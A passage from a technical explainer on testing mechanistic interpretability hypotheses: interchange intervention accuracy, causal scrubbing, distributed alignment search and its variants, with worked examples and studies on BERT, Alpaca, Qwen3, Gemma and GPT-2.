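| Effect of the swap | Matches on the 60 "no change" pairs | Matches on the 40 "change" pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| As predicted on 16 of the 40 pairs, otherwise none | 60 | 16 | 76% |
| Always reverses the answer | 0 | 40 | 40% |
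| Always as predicted | 60 | 40 | 100% |

The site with an IIA of 76 percent produced the predicted change in only 16 of 40 cases, or 40 percent. The third row shows why the other 60 pairs should be reported too. A swap that reverses every answer, regardless of what the source contains, gets a perfect score on the 40 pairs. Averaging the success rates on the two groups of pairs gives 50 percent for the useless sites in the first and third rows, as a balanced sample would.

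Geiger and colleagues call a pair of inputs "impactful" if the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the output, and they calculated success rates for sites in BERT using only these pairs.

The correction matters more in some tasks than in others. A site with no effect scores 55.6 percent in the shape-matching task but far less in the addition task, because two inputs seldom have the same x + y. The first neuron of Network A, which nothing downstream uses, would score 6.7 percent for x + y over all one million pairs of inputs. The second neuron holds the final answer and would score 10 percent, because copying that answer gives the right result only when the two inputs have the same z. A score of 50 percent would be strong evidence that a site has some causal role in the addition task, but in the shape-matching task a site with no effect scores higher than that.

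### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a related test. In an interchange intervention, researchers usually change a variable's value and check whether the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they replace activations with others that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, then measure how much of the network's performance remains.

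The hypothesis again consists of an algorithm and a list of the network parts that hold its variables. It permits two kinds of replacement:

- If a part holds a variable, researchers may replace its activations with those from any other input on which the variable has the same value.
- If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, they may replace its activations with those from any input at all.

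Scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, starting at the output and working towards the input. Suppose the hypothesis for Network B is that the first hidden neuron holds x + y, the third holds z, and the second is irrelevant. On the base (1, 2, 3), the first neuron could take its value from (3, 0, 8), where x + y is also 3. The third could take its value from (7, 7, 3), and the second from (4, 5, 6), which sets it to 15. B still outputs 3 + 3 = 6. Under the same replacements, Network A outputs 15 because its output depends on the second neuron. If the researchers had replaced only the first neuron, A would have passed, because that neuron doesn't affect its output.

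Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and that a third head checks that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones as the sequence is read from left to right. The unbalanced sequence "())(" passes the first two heads' check but fails the third head's. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still classify "(())" as balanced when researchers replace the first two heads' activations with those from "())(".

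The usual measure of performance is the loss, the error score that training reduces. Researchers compare the average loss after scrubbing with the original average, and often report the share of loss recovered:

recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss after randomly matching its outputs with the correct answers. If the original loss is 0.2, the shuffled loss 1.2 and the scrubbed loss 0.4, the hypothesis recovers (1.2 − 0.4) / (1.2 − 0.2), or 80 percent.

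Many earlier studies disabled a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research objects that this can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. For example, if a neuron is always either −1 or 1, both zero and the average may be values it never takes. Replacing the activation with one from another real input keeps the component within its usual range of values and removes only its connection with the current input.

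### What each test catches

An interchange test can examine one variable and leave the rest of the network unexplained. In Network B, the first neuron scores 100 percent for x + y whether or not the researchers know where z is. Scrubbing is more likely to expose gaps in a hypothesis. If the hypothesis omits the third neuron, scrubbing gives that neuron the z of a random input, and the network's answer is usually wrong. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed mechanism.

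Scrubbing can also mix more inputs than ordinary swaps can. Suppose an early component sends its result both to a late component and straight to the output, and the late component also reads the input directly. An ordinary swap of the early component changes what both the late component and the output receive. Scrubbing treats every path from input to output as if it had its own copy of the components on it, a step called treeification, so the late component can receive the early component's result from one input while the output receives it from another. Jenner and colleagues show that ordinary swaps in such a network can mix at most two inputs in the output, whereas scrubbing can mix three. Some wrong hypotheses may fail only on these extra mixtures. The separate copies also let researchers state narrower claims, for example that one attention head matters only to a single later head.

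On the other hand, scrubbing never changes the value of a variable in the algorithm, so it can't check the effect of such a change. Suppose someone proposes that Network B computes x + y correctly but then subtracts z. An interchange test rejects this, since the algorithm predicts 9 − 3 = 6 where B outputs 12. Scrubbing gives this wrong algorithm the same score as the right one, because it uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs count as equivalent at each variable, and the final subtraction doesn't affect that.

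The extreme case in Jenner and colleagues' comparison is an explanation in which every component stores everything it receives. Hardly any two inputs are equivalent under it, so scrubbing has nothing to replace and the explanation gets a perfect score. It fails under interchange interventions because an algorithm that only stores its input doesn't predict the network's answers. Scrubbing also compares averages, so errors can cancel. If the replacements raise the loss by 0.5 on one input and lower it by 0.5 on another, the average stays the same, whereas IIA checks each swap separately.

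Both tests check only the final output, so they can accept mechanisms that don't exist. If a network always gives the same answer, an explanation with any intermediate steps will pass as long as it ends with that answer. More generally, when an algorithm has several intermediate variables, an IIA of 100 percent doesn't guarantee that each of them took the right value after every swap. Jenner and colleagues discuss a third method, locally consistent abstraction, which learns an explicit map for each variable and checks the algorithm one step at a time. It can reject invented steps, but it will often accept an explanation that includes only one of two duplicate mechanisms.

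Checking one step at a time also keeps small errors from compounding. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the proposed algorithm is the same simulation with less precise numbers. Each step is almost right, but over a long run the differences grow until the outputs are unrelated. The algorithm would appear completely wrong under both interchange interventions and scrubbing.

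The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest method, followed by locally consistent abstraction and then causal scrubbing. Jenner and colleagues argue that no such ranking holds below full causal abstraction, because each of the other methods probably accepts some explanations that another rejects. They hadn't written down a counterexample for every pair, but the extra mixtures that treeification allows are a good reason to doubt that scrubbing is the most permissive.

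Those extra mixtures take a lot of computation. If a path can pass through or skip each of 12 layers, there are 4,096 paths, and with 24 layers there are almost 17 million. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, and uses it only for simple ones in which each path either matters or doesn't. An interchange intervention needs only one run for each source and one for the base. The number of combinations of sites still grows exponentially, so researchers test a sample of them. Jenner and colleagues are unsure how strict the test remains with sampling.

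## Learning where a variable is stored

Whole-neuron swaps failed on Network D because x + y lies along a direction that combines its two neurons. Researchers can't guess such a direction in a layer with thousands of neurons, so they find it with gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction also used to train neural networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS).

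### Why searching neuron by neuron fails

Suppose a network stores two variables, p and q, in a two-neuron hidden state h = (p + q, p − q). The neurons sum to 2p, and the first minus the second is 2q. On the base input, p is −1 and q is 1, so the hidden state is (0, −2). On the source input, p is 1 and q is −1, so the hidden state is (0, 2). A researcher wants to give p its source value and keep q at its base value.

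| What the researcher swaps | Hidden state afterwards | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| First neuron | (0, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Both neurons | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The first neuron is 0 on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. Swapping the second neuron changes both variables. Only swapping along the direction (1, 1) changes p alone. After that swap, the neurons add up to 2, as on the source, and their difference is still 2, as on the base.

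A researcher who tried only whole neurons would wrongly conclude that this layer doesn't store p separately. A longer search wouldn't help, because the table already covers every group of neurons.

Even a small rotation can make copying a single neuron fail. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The inputs are coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, and the hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "true" if the sum of its two hidden neurons is more than 1.8. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. If the algorithm takes its first value from the source, it outputs "true". But copying the first neuron from the source raises the network's sum from 0.60 to only 1.54, so it still answers "false". If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the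 sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

Even if some group of neurons holds the variable, finding it by trial and error can take too long. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. Geiger and colleagues' search tested roughly one group per second. At that speed, testing all the groups would take 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

### The DAS intervention

DAS replaces the part of the base's hidden state that lies in a chosen subspace, a set of directions that can change while everything at right angles to them stays fixed:

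h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The two hidden states each contain d numbers. R is a matrix with d rows and k columns, and its columns are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract the base's hidden state from the source's.
2. Multiply by Rᵀ to measure this difference along each of the k directions.
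3. Multiply by R to turn the k measurements back into a vector of d numbers.
4. Add that vector to the base's hidden state.

In the worked case, k is 1 and R is the direction (1, 1) divided by √2, which gives it length 1. The difference between the states is (0, 4). Its component along R is about 2.83, and multiplying R by this number gives (2, 2). Adding (2, 2) to (0, −2) gives (2, 0), as in the table.

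The length of R matters because if R were (1, 1), the same steps would add (4, 4) and produce the state (4, 2). Then p would be 3, which is not its value on either input.

Geiger and colleagues get the same result by rotating the whole hidden state, replacing k of the new coordinates and rotating back. This formulation shows how to handle several variables. Each variable gets its own coordinates and may have its own source, while the remaining coordinates keep their base values.

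DAS relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store variables in linear subspaces of their hidden states. It also requires the subspaces for different variables to be at right angles. If the network stored p and q as h = (p + q, q), a swap along (1, 0) would change p by the difference in p plus the difference in q between the two inputs, and no other single direction would change p correctly. A more flexible map could separate p and q, but non-linear maps are harder to learn and can fit far too much.

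### Training R

R starts out random. For each training pair, the algorithm provides the answer that the network should give after the swap. The cross-entropy loss measures how much probability the network gives to that answer:

L(R) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(A(b, s))

Here A(b, s) is the algorithm's output for base b and source s, and P is the probability the network assigns to this output after a swap with the current R. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum if that probability is 50 percent, and 0.11 if it is 90 percent. IIA can't be the loss because it changes only when an answer flips, so it usually gives gradient descent no information about which way to turn R.

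The gradient passes back through the network's later layers to R, which is the only thing updated. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen, so DAS can't train the network to do the task. But it searches over a great many subspaces, and some of them may control the output without playing any part in the network's normal computation.

An ordinary gradient step would also leave R's columns no longer orthogonal. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) avoids this by training an unconstrained matrix and using QR decomposition before every swap to convert it to one with orthonormal columns.

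### What researchers still have to choose

DAS looks for directions within one site, so researchers have to choose the layer and token position, and they usually repeat the training at many of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a study of how to diagnose imperfect alignments, trains a one-dimensional swap at every candidate layer and position, with five passes through the data each time. At a bad site, IIA stays close to the score of a site with no effect. The layer may come before the network has computed the variable, or so late that only the final answer is left.

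The number of directions, k, can also be too small or too large. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, one direction can't represent them, because a circle needs two dimensions. When k is too small, the score keeps rising as researchers increase k. When k is too large, the subspace includes other variables, and when k equals d, the swap replaces the whole hidden state. Two signs that k is too large are that the score hardly falls when researchers reduce k, and that swapping one variable also changes another.

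Trying several values of k can show how many directions an effect needs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied what distinguishes correct from incorrect statements inside language models. Pushing the hidden state along a direction had already shown that the direction affects the output, but not how many directions were needed. A DAS sweep over k found that five or fewer were enough.

Poor training pairs can lead DAS to the wrong variable. If the algorithm's prediction matches the source's own answer on every training pair, R can get a perfect score by locating the final answer instead of the intermediate variable. The score then falls sharply on pairs where the prediction and the source's answer differ. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains on minimal pairs, in which the two inputs are almost identical.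 These pairs make it clear which difference changed the output, but a subspace that also carries other information will pass, because the inputs agree on nearly everything else. Keeping k at 1, as that study does, limits how much other information the subspace can carry.

With too few pairs, the training score will be much higher than the score on new pairs. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* sets aside part of the training data and keeps the version of R that scores best on that part.

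Gradient descent can also get stuck, so researchers train R from several random starting points, or seeds. If the scores vary widely, a low score from one seed is poor evidence that the variable is absent. Geiger and colleagues report the best score from three seeds. This is reasonable for testing whether a good subspace exists, but it overstates what a typical run finds.

### Hierarchical equality

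Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the shape-matching task from earlier sections, which they call hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the network has to compute (a = b) = (c = d). This time they trained a network with three hidden layers instead of building one by hand, and they represented each object as a list of random numbers. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network made no mistakes, even on objects that weren't in the training data.

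They compared three algorithms that solve the task. The first stores whether a = b and whether c = d. The second stores only whether a = b and computes the rest in the final step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. For each algorithm, they trained R on 640,000 swaps. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight directions for each variable.

| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
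|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| The verdict on the first pair | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is 50 percent, so the first layer holds the verdicts and the later layers no longer do, presumably because the network has already compared them. The score also depended on k, the number of directions per verdict. For both verdicts in the first layer, it was 88 percent with one direction each and 97 percent with two. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60 percent, and replacing the learned directions with the closest whole neurons gave 73 percent, so without DAS, researchers would probably have rejected an algorithm that fits perfectly.

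These scores come from the training pairs. That is normally a serious weakness, but it matters less here because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters, too few to memorise 640,000 swaps.

Network C scored 100 percent for x + y while storing x and y separately. Likewise, the subspace that scored perfectly for "a = b" might contain the two objects themselves, with later layers comparing them. To test this, Geiger and colleagues froze R and trained a second rotation inside the subspace to find the identity of the first object. Its IIA was 51 percent, so the subspace seems to store whether the objects are equal, but not the identity of the first object.

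### Lexical entailment

The same check gave the opposite result for language. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". Every taxi is a car, so the first sentence entails the second. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. People who are not playing any instrument are not playing sitars, but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. BERT learned to get every example right.

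The proposed algorithm has two yes-or-no variables: whether the first word entails the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation. The algorithm reverses the word relation if there is a negation. The researchers looked for both variables at the special token whose final hidden state BERT uses to classify the pair. IIA was 100 percent in layer 9 of 12, with 256 directions for each variable. It was 67 percent in layer 7 and 86 percent in layer 11. The closest whole-neuron alignment scored 51 percent in all three layers.

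The researchers concluded that the layer 9 subspace that appeared to store the entailment relation between the two words actually held a data structure containing the two words' identities. When they trained a second rotation inside this subspace, half of its directions were enough to swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97 to 98 percent.

A swap that seemed to replace "entails" with "does not entail" was actually replacing one pair of words with another, and the later layers then computed the relation between the words. As with Network C, the site scored 100 percent even though the network had not yet combined the information stored there, so the algorithm incorrectly described when BERT compares the words.

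The check can detect only the components that researchers think to look for. In the equality network, they looked for the identity of the first object, so the subspace could still hold some other combination of the inputs.

### Boundless DAS

The original method requires training R again for each value of k. For a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions, that would mean up to 1,024 runs per site. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with its directions.

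Boundless DAS rotates the hidden state and gives each variable a block of neighbouring coordinates. Training adjusts the positions where the block starts and ends, here called c₁ and c₂. Gradient descent can't move a sharp boundary, so each coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1:

mᵢ = σ((i − c₁) / β) × σ((c₂ − i) / β)

The sigmoid function σ turns large negative numbers into values near 0 and large positive numbers into values near 1. The swap then sets coordinate i to (1 − mᵢ) times its base value plus mᵢ times its source value.

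The temperature β controls how blurred the boundaries are, and it falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. Suppose a block runs from 0 to 100. At the start, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.47 and coordinate 110, just outside the block, has a weight of 0.41. Both affect the loss, so training can adjust the boundary between them. By the end, their weights are practically 1 and 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round all weights to 0 or 1, so every coordinate comes entirely from one input.

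When no useful subspace exists, the block can shrink to zero dimensions, a clear sign of a bad site. In successful runs on a language model, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the hidden state. That is 200 to 400 directions for a yes-or-no variable, so the learned size is better read as sufficient than as the smallest possible.

### The Alpaca study

Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. They knew of no earlier work that had applied causal abstraction to a large general-purpose language model. They struggled to find a suitable task because the public models of the time failed most problems that needed an intermediate step. They settled on price tagging, in which Alpaca is instructed to say yes if an amount lies between two given prices and no otherwise. Alpaca got 85 percent of these questions right.

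The researchers wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly. For each one, they trained on 20,000 swaps at seven layers and at every token position from the first digit of the amount on. They also tried the token just before the amount as a control, because Alpaca processes text from left to right and cannot have compared the amount with anything by then. The table gives the best IIA on 1,000 new swaps and the score for a random rotation.

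| Algorithm | What it stores | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the two prices | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two prices | 72% | about 60% |

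One of their examples shows how a swap can distinguish these algorithms. The base input has prices of $2.50 and $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, which is too low. The source input has prices of $3.50 and $8.50 and an amount of $9.50, which is too high. Both answers are "no". If the site stores whether the amount is above the lower price, the swap changes that value to "above". The base amount is already below its upper price, so the output becomes "yes". If the site stores the midpoint or the two prices, the output stays "no".

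Both algorithms that check a boundary did much better than the other two. Their best site was around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount, and the final token held the same information in later layers. At one such site, the alignment for both boundaries scored 83 percent, compared with 53 percent for a random rotation.

The study leaves open which of the two leading algorithms Alpaca uses, but both include a check of the lower price. One also includes a check of the upper price. The small difference in their scores is weak evidence against that second check, because searching for two variables at once is harder. The low score for bracket identity applies only to the positions the researchers searched. They didn't search the earlier positions, where Alpaca processes the two prices before it reaches the amount.

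Wu and colleagues then froze the learned alignments and changed the prompts:

- An alignment trained with the prices $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94 percent. With $2.51 and $5.51, it scored 95 percent.
- They put unrelated sentences in front of the prompt, such as one about pigeons that love rooftop cinemas. The best IIA was 83 percent, compared with 86 percent in the main experiment.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The best IIA was again 83 percent, though the alignment transferred poorly in the last few layers at the final token, where Alpaca appears to combine the verdict with the words for the answer.

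These results are better evidence than the original scores, because a subspace that only pushed Alpaca towards the word "yes" would help little when the answer is "True", and one tied to $5.49 would fail at $2.51. The researchers also trained Boundless DAS on a model of the same design with random weights. The best site reached 69 percent, barely more than the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer, and this alignment scored zero in every transfer test.

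Wu and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that Alpaca uses the same mechanism even when it fails. On inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, the best IIA was 71 percent, which they compare with a task accuracy of zero. But if a swap has no effect, Alpaca keeps its wrong answer, and with only two possible answers, that answer matches the algorithm's whenever the swap changes the algorithm's answer. A site with no effect could therefore score about 50 percent, which is a fairer baseline than zero.

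### Comparing quantities in Qwen3 and Olmo 3

Alpaca is now an old and weak model, but researchers still use essentially the same method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer.

On a logarithmic scale, the task becomes a sum. The number 110 is 1.96 units larger than 1.2, and a centimetre is 2 units smaller than a metre. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer than 110 cm. All the models were less accurate when the total was close to zero.

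Sasaki and colleagues tested four sets of variables that a model might store:

- the difference between the two numbers and the difference between the two units
- the length of each quantity on a common scale, as if the model had converted both to metres
- the difference between the two numbers, and each unit separately
- each number and each unit separately

They gave each set of variables 1,024 directions, divided equally among the variables. Each variable had its own source input. They trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 others, half of which should change the answer, so chance was 50 percent.

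The effects were strongest at the last token of the second unit, where a model has first read everything it needs. There, the two differences gave the highest IIA in every reported layer. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their IIA across three seeds was about 88 percent in layer 8 and 92 to 96 percent in layer 20. The other three sets scored lower, but above chance. The order was the same with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048 directions, so it doesn't depend on one choice of k.

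The comparison with the common scale is the fairest, because both sets have two variables with 512 directions each. A set with three or four variables is at a disadvantage because it has to combine more source inputs correctly. Even so, 512 directions is a lot for a variable that is one number, and the subspaces may well contain more than the two differences.

The title refers to heuristics, but DAS supports only part of that claim. The researchers predicted the result of each swap by adding the two differences and checking the sign, which is an exact way to solve the task. Their evidence for heuristics comes from a separate analysis of the Qwen3 model's preferences between the two answers. When the quantities were nearly equal, which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76 percent of the variation in these preferences, while the exact total explained 2 percent.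 Together, the experiments suggest that the model stores the two differences but combines them crudely.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, found that alignments don't always transfer as well as Alpaca's did. They used Boundless DAS to study how models choose pronouns in texts that call a technician "they", then a customer "she", and then refer to the technician again. A model could reuse "they", repeat the most recent pronoun, "she", or follow a stereotype and choose "he". The researchers trained a subspace for each possibility, then froze all three and tested them on datasets designed to tell the possibilities apart. In Gemma-2 9B, the subspace for the most recent pronoun scored 99 percent on one dataset, 12 percent on another and zero on the third.

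The subspaces for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype tended to score high and low on the same datasets, whereas one would expect some variation between subspaces that hold different things. Trinley and colleagues concluded that the two overlap. Training a separate subspace for each hypothesis therefore doesn't show that the network has a separate variable for each.

### Later variants

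Ordinary DAS rewards a swap for changing the intended variable, but penalises it for changing other variables only if the training pairs test for this. Multi-task DAS explicitly trains the swap to leave other variables unchanged. If a swap is supposed to change the country that a model associates with Paris, for example, the loss also penalises it for changing the answer to a question about another attribute, such as the city's language.

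*Programmable Semantic Interventions* also requires that researchers can write a chosen value into the subspace without a source input. Its loss has one term for ordinary swaps and another for a learned edit that should produce the chosen result, and both terms train the same subspace. The edit is useful for steering a model, but it is a separate learned component, so its success alone doesn't show that the model normally stores the variable in that subspace.

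*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of token position. It trains a hypernetwork, a second network that provides settings for the first, to find the positions where a concept is stored and construct the directions to swap there. On Llama 3 8B, it achieved the best results yet on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the concepts in a hidden state. But a powerful hypernetwork might put new information into the model instead of finding what is already there, which makes false positives a greater concern. Sun and colleagues describe design decisions meant to reduce this risk.

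## When the algorithm fits only some inputs

Trained networks seldom give a clean pass or a clean fail. Suppose an algorithm has an IIA of 78 percent at some site, well above the score of a site with no effect. More than one swap in five still gives the wrong output, and there are several possible reasons:

- The network follows the algorithm, but noise in its activations sometimes tips the output the wrong way after a swap.
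- The site holds the variable, but DAS has learned a poor subspace, perhaps because training got stuck or k was too small.
- The algorithm lacks a variable. The site holds one part of the value that the researchers were looking for, and the network keeps the rest elsewhere.
- The algorithm predicts the network's response to swaps on some inputs and not on others. This is partial implementation.

Researchers can check for a poor subspace by retraining with other seeds and other values of k. The remaining explanations are harder to tell apart. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a 70 percent success rate means that an account is mostly right or completely misleading, and the average alone doesn't show which.

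Two networks can have almost the same IIA but fail in different ways. For example, both might be tested on all 10,000 ordered pairs of 100 inputs. In the first network, every swap has a 22 percent chance of failing, whichever inputs it involves, so the expected IIA is 78 percent. In the second, the algorithm is exactly right for 88 of the inputs, and every swap that involves any of the other 12 fails, so the IIA is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77 percent. Only in the second network could a researcher find out what is special about the 12 inputs and improve the algorithm.

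### The interchangeability graph

To see where the failures are, researchers draw a graph in which each input is a point. They join two inputs with a line, called an edge, if the swap succeeds in both directions, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the swaps must succeed for all of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* calls this the interchangeability graph.

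A clique is a group of inputs in which every pair is joined. The algorithm predicts the output of every swap within a clique, so the abstraction holds exactly on those inputs, as far as interchange interventions can test it. In the second network of the example, the 88 inputs form a clique. In the first, each pair has a 61 percent chance (0.78 × 0.78) of being joined, and the largest clique would usually contain only about 12 inputs.

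The density of the graph is the share of possible edges that are present. It is usually lower than the IIA, because a pair that succeeds in only one direction counts half towards the IIA but adds no edge. With a density of 24 percent, the IIA can be anywhere between 24 and 62 percent.

Nobody knows a fast way to find the largest clique in every graph, so researchers use greedy searches, which build a clique one input at a time and can miss larger ones.

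A large clique can form even at a site that has no effect on the output. If two inputs have the same value for the variable, the algorithm predicts that swapping it will change nothing, so such a site passes the test. All the correctly answered inputs that share a value therefore form a clique there. A clique is evidence for the algorithm only if it contains many pairs for which the swap should change the output and does.

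### First uses on language

Researchers first used such groups to study how BERT handles entailment and negation. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and the same sentence with "flowers" in place of "plants". In 1,202 of the pairs, the changed word comes after "not".

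BERT itself behaved like an algorithm that fits only some inputs. After training on ordinary sentence pairs, it got 94.4 percent of the examples without negation right and 2.2 percent of those with it. An algorithm that compares the two differing words and ignores "not" would score about the same. Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on negated examples. It got 90.0 percent right on new negated examples whose differing words had not appeared in that further training.

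They wanted to know whether this retrained BERT stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if there is a "not". They considered 36 sites, covering 12 layers at each of three token positions (the two differing words and the special token that BERT uses for classification). Testing every pair of examples at every site would have taken too much computation, so they tried random swaps at each site and picked the most promising one, the second sentence's differing word in layer 3. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

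A greedy search found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which every swap gave the predicted output. The researchers ruled out chance by calculating that, if swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be less than one in a hundred million. A site with no effect could still produce a group of up to 1,339 examples, because half of the examples share each word relation. But many swaps within each group also changed BERT's answer, which wouldn't happen if the site had no effect.

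Still, 98 examples are less than 4 percent of the data. They are also similar in meaning, and contain only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "flowers" rather than "plants"). So the experiment supports a claim about a small part of the task, and the word "partially" in the paper's title is accurate.

Although the groups are small, BERT may use the same algorithm on the remaining examples. Geiger and colleagues point out that they tested only one site in full, that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and that swapping whole hidden states may be too crude. The last caveat mattered, because DAS later found a subspace in a similarly trained BERT that scored 100 percent, although it held the two words and not their relation.

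The 2021 study of artificial sentences with several quantifiers also looked for the largest groups of inputs on which the algorithm fitted perfectly. It compared BERT with a simpler baseline built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. BERT's hidden states matched parts of the proposed algorithm's structure, while the baseline's matched none of it. The comparison shows that a network can learn something about the task and still fail the test.

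### Combining several algorithms

A strict clique excludes an input if even one swap fails. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid and instead let different algorithms apply to different inputs.

This idea came from experiments on a GPT-2 model that adds three numbers, x, y and z. For each candidate algorithm, the researchers used DAS to look for a 256-dimensional subspace across all the token positions of a layer. The network held x, y and z separately up to layer 4, and only their sum remained in layer 11. In the layers between, only the trivial model, in which P is already the answer, scored 100 percent. Of the rest, the models for x + y and for z scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can use x when it processes y, but not z, which comes later. From the mixed scores in these middle layers, the researchers inferred that the network holds different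 quantities for different inputs at the same layer.

A combined model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a causal model to each. For each input, the intermediate variables of its group's model take values and those of the other models stay empty. For example, Pîslar and colleagues describe a network that sums x, y and z. It adds x and y first if x is at most 3, adds y and z first if x is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three in one step if x is larger.

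The trivial model can take any inputs that are left over, so a combined model can always reach 100 percent by handing more inputs to it. The method therefore reports two numbers. Faithfulness is the IIA, and strength is the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the trivial one:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs)

A researcher who insists on higher faithfulness usually has to accept lower strength. To find a good assignment for a chosen minimum IIA, called λ, the researchers build a graph for each candidate model. An edge has weight 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions and 0.5 if it succeeds in one. The average weight over all possible edges is then the IIA. The assignment works as follows:

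1. For each model, rank the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph.
2. Go down the ranking and add each input to the model's group, unless that would lower the group's IIA below λ.
3. Give the largest of the resulting groups to its model and remove those inputs from all the graphs.
4. Repeat until no model can take any more inputs, then assign the rest to the trivial model.

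In a small example with eight inputs and λ = 0.4, one model's graph has an IIA of 8/28, or 29 percent. The search accepts the four best-connected inputs and the sixth, and these five have an IIA of 45 percent. The other three have no edges between them in the second model's graph, so they go to the trivial model. The result has a strength of 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

Pîslar and colleagues applied this to layer 7 of the addition network. When they required an IIA of at least 90 percent, combinations such as z with y + z explained more of the 1,000 inputs than either model alone, and a combination of all the candidates explained the most. When they required only 80 percent, combining models made no difference.

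They also tested layer 10 of the network that evaluates expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which has 64 possible inputs. When IIA had to be 100 percent, no single model explained more than half of the inputs. One combination of two models explained 75 percent. The first model stores whether a "not" stands before X, and the second stores the value of the first term in the bracket. Replacing the second model with the De Morgan version, which moves the outer "not" inside the bracket before storing that term's value, raised the share to 88 percent.

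Even if the De Morgan model fits some of the inputs, that doesn't show that GPT-2 uses De Morgan's laws on them. The two algorithms make different predictions only for pairs in which exactly one input has an outer "not". Suppose the network never uses De Morgan's laws and instead stores the first term's value. The De Morgan model would still correctly predict every swap among the 32 inputs without an outer "not", and every swap among the 32 inputs with one. A search for inputs that fit the De Morgan model would therefore tend to exclude the pairs that could refute it.

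Lowering the threshold does not help with this. At 80 percent, each model on its own covered all 64 inputs, so an IIA of 80 percent on this task gives little evidence for one algorithm over another.

When models are combined, the method scores each one only on swaps within its own group of inputs, so it also doesn't test swaps that take the base from one group and the source from another. If two models apply to 50 and 25 percent of the inputs, the strength is 75 percent, but the tested swaps make up only 31 percent of all base-source pairs (0.5² + 0.25²).

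### Finding a missing variable

*Bucketing the Good Apples* instead uses the groups to find out what the algorithm left out. The study first removes inputs that the network gets wrong, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the algorithm. After finding a candidate site, it builds the graph and looks for groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs are joined. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, keeps adding the input that leaves the group densest, and selects the largest group it finds. It can then repeat on the remaining inputs. Finally, the researchers train a classifier to predict a new input's group.

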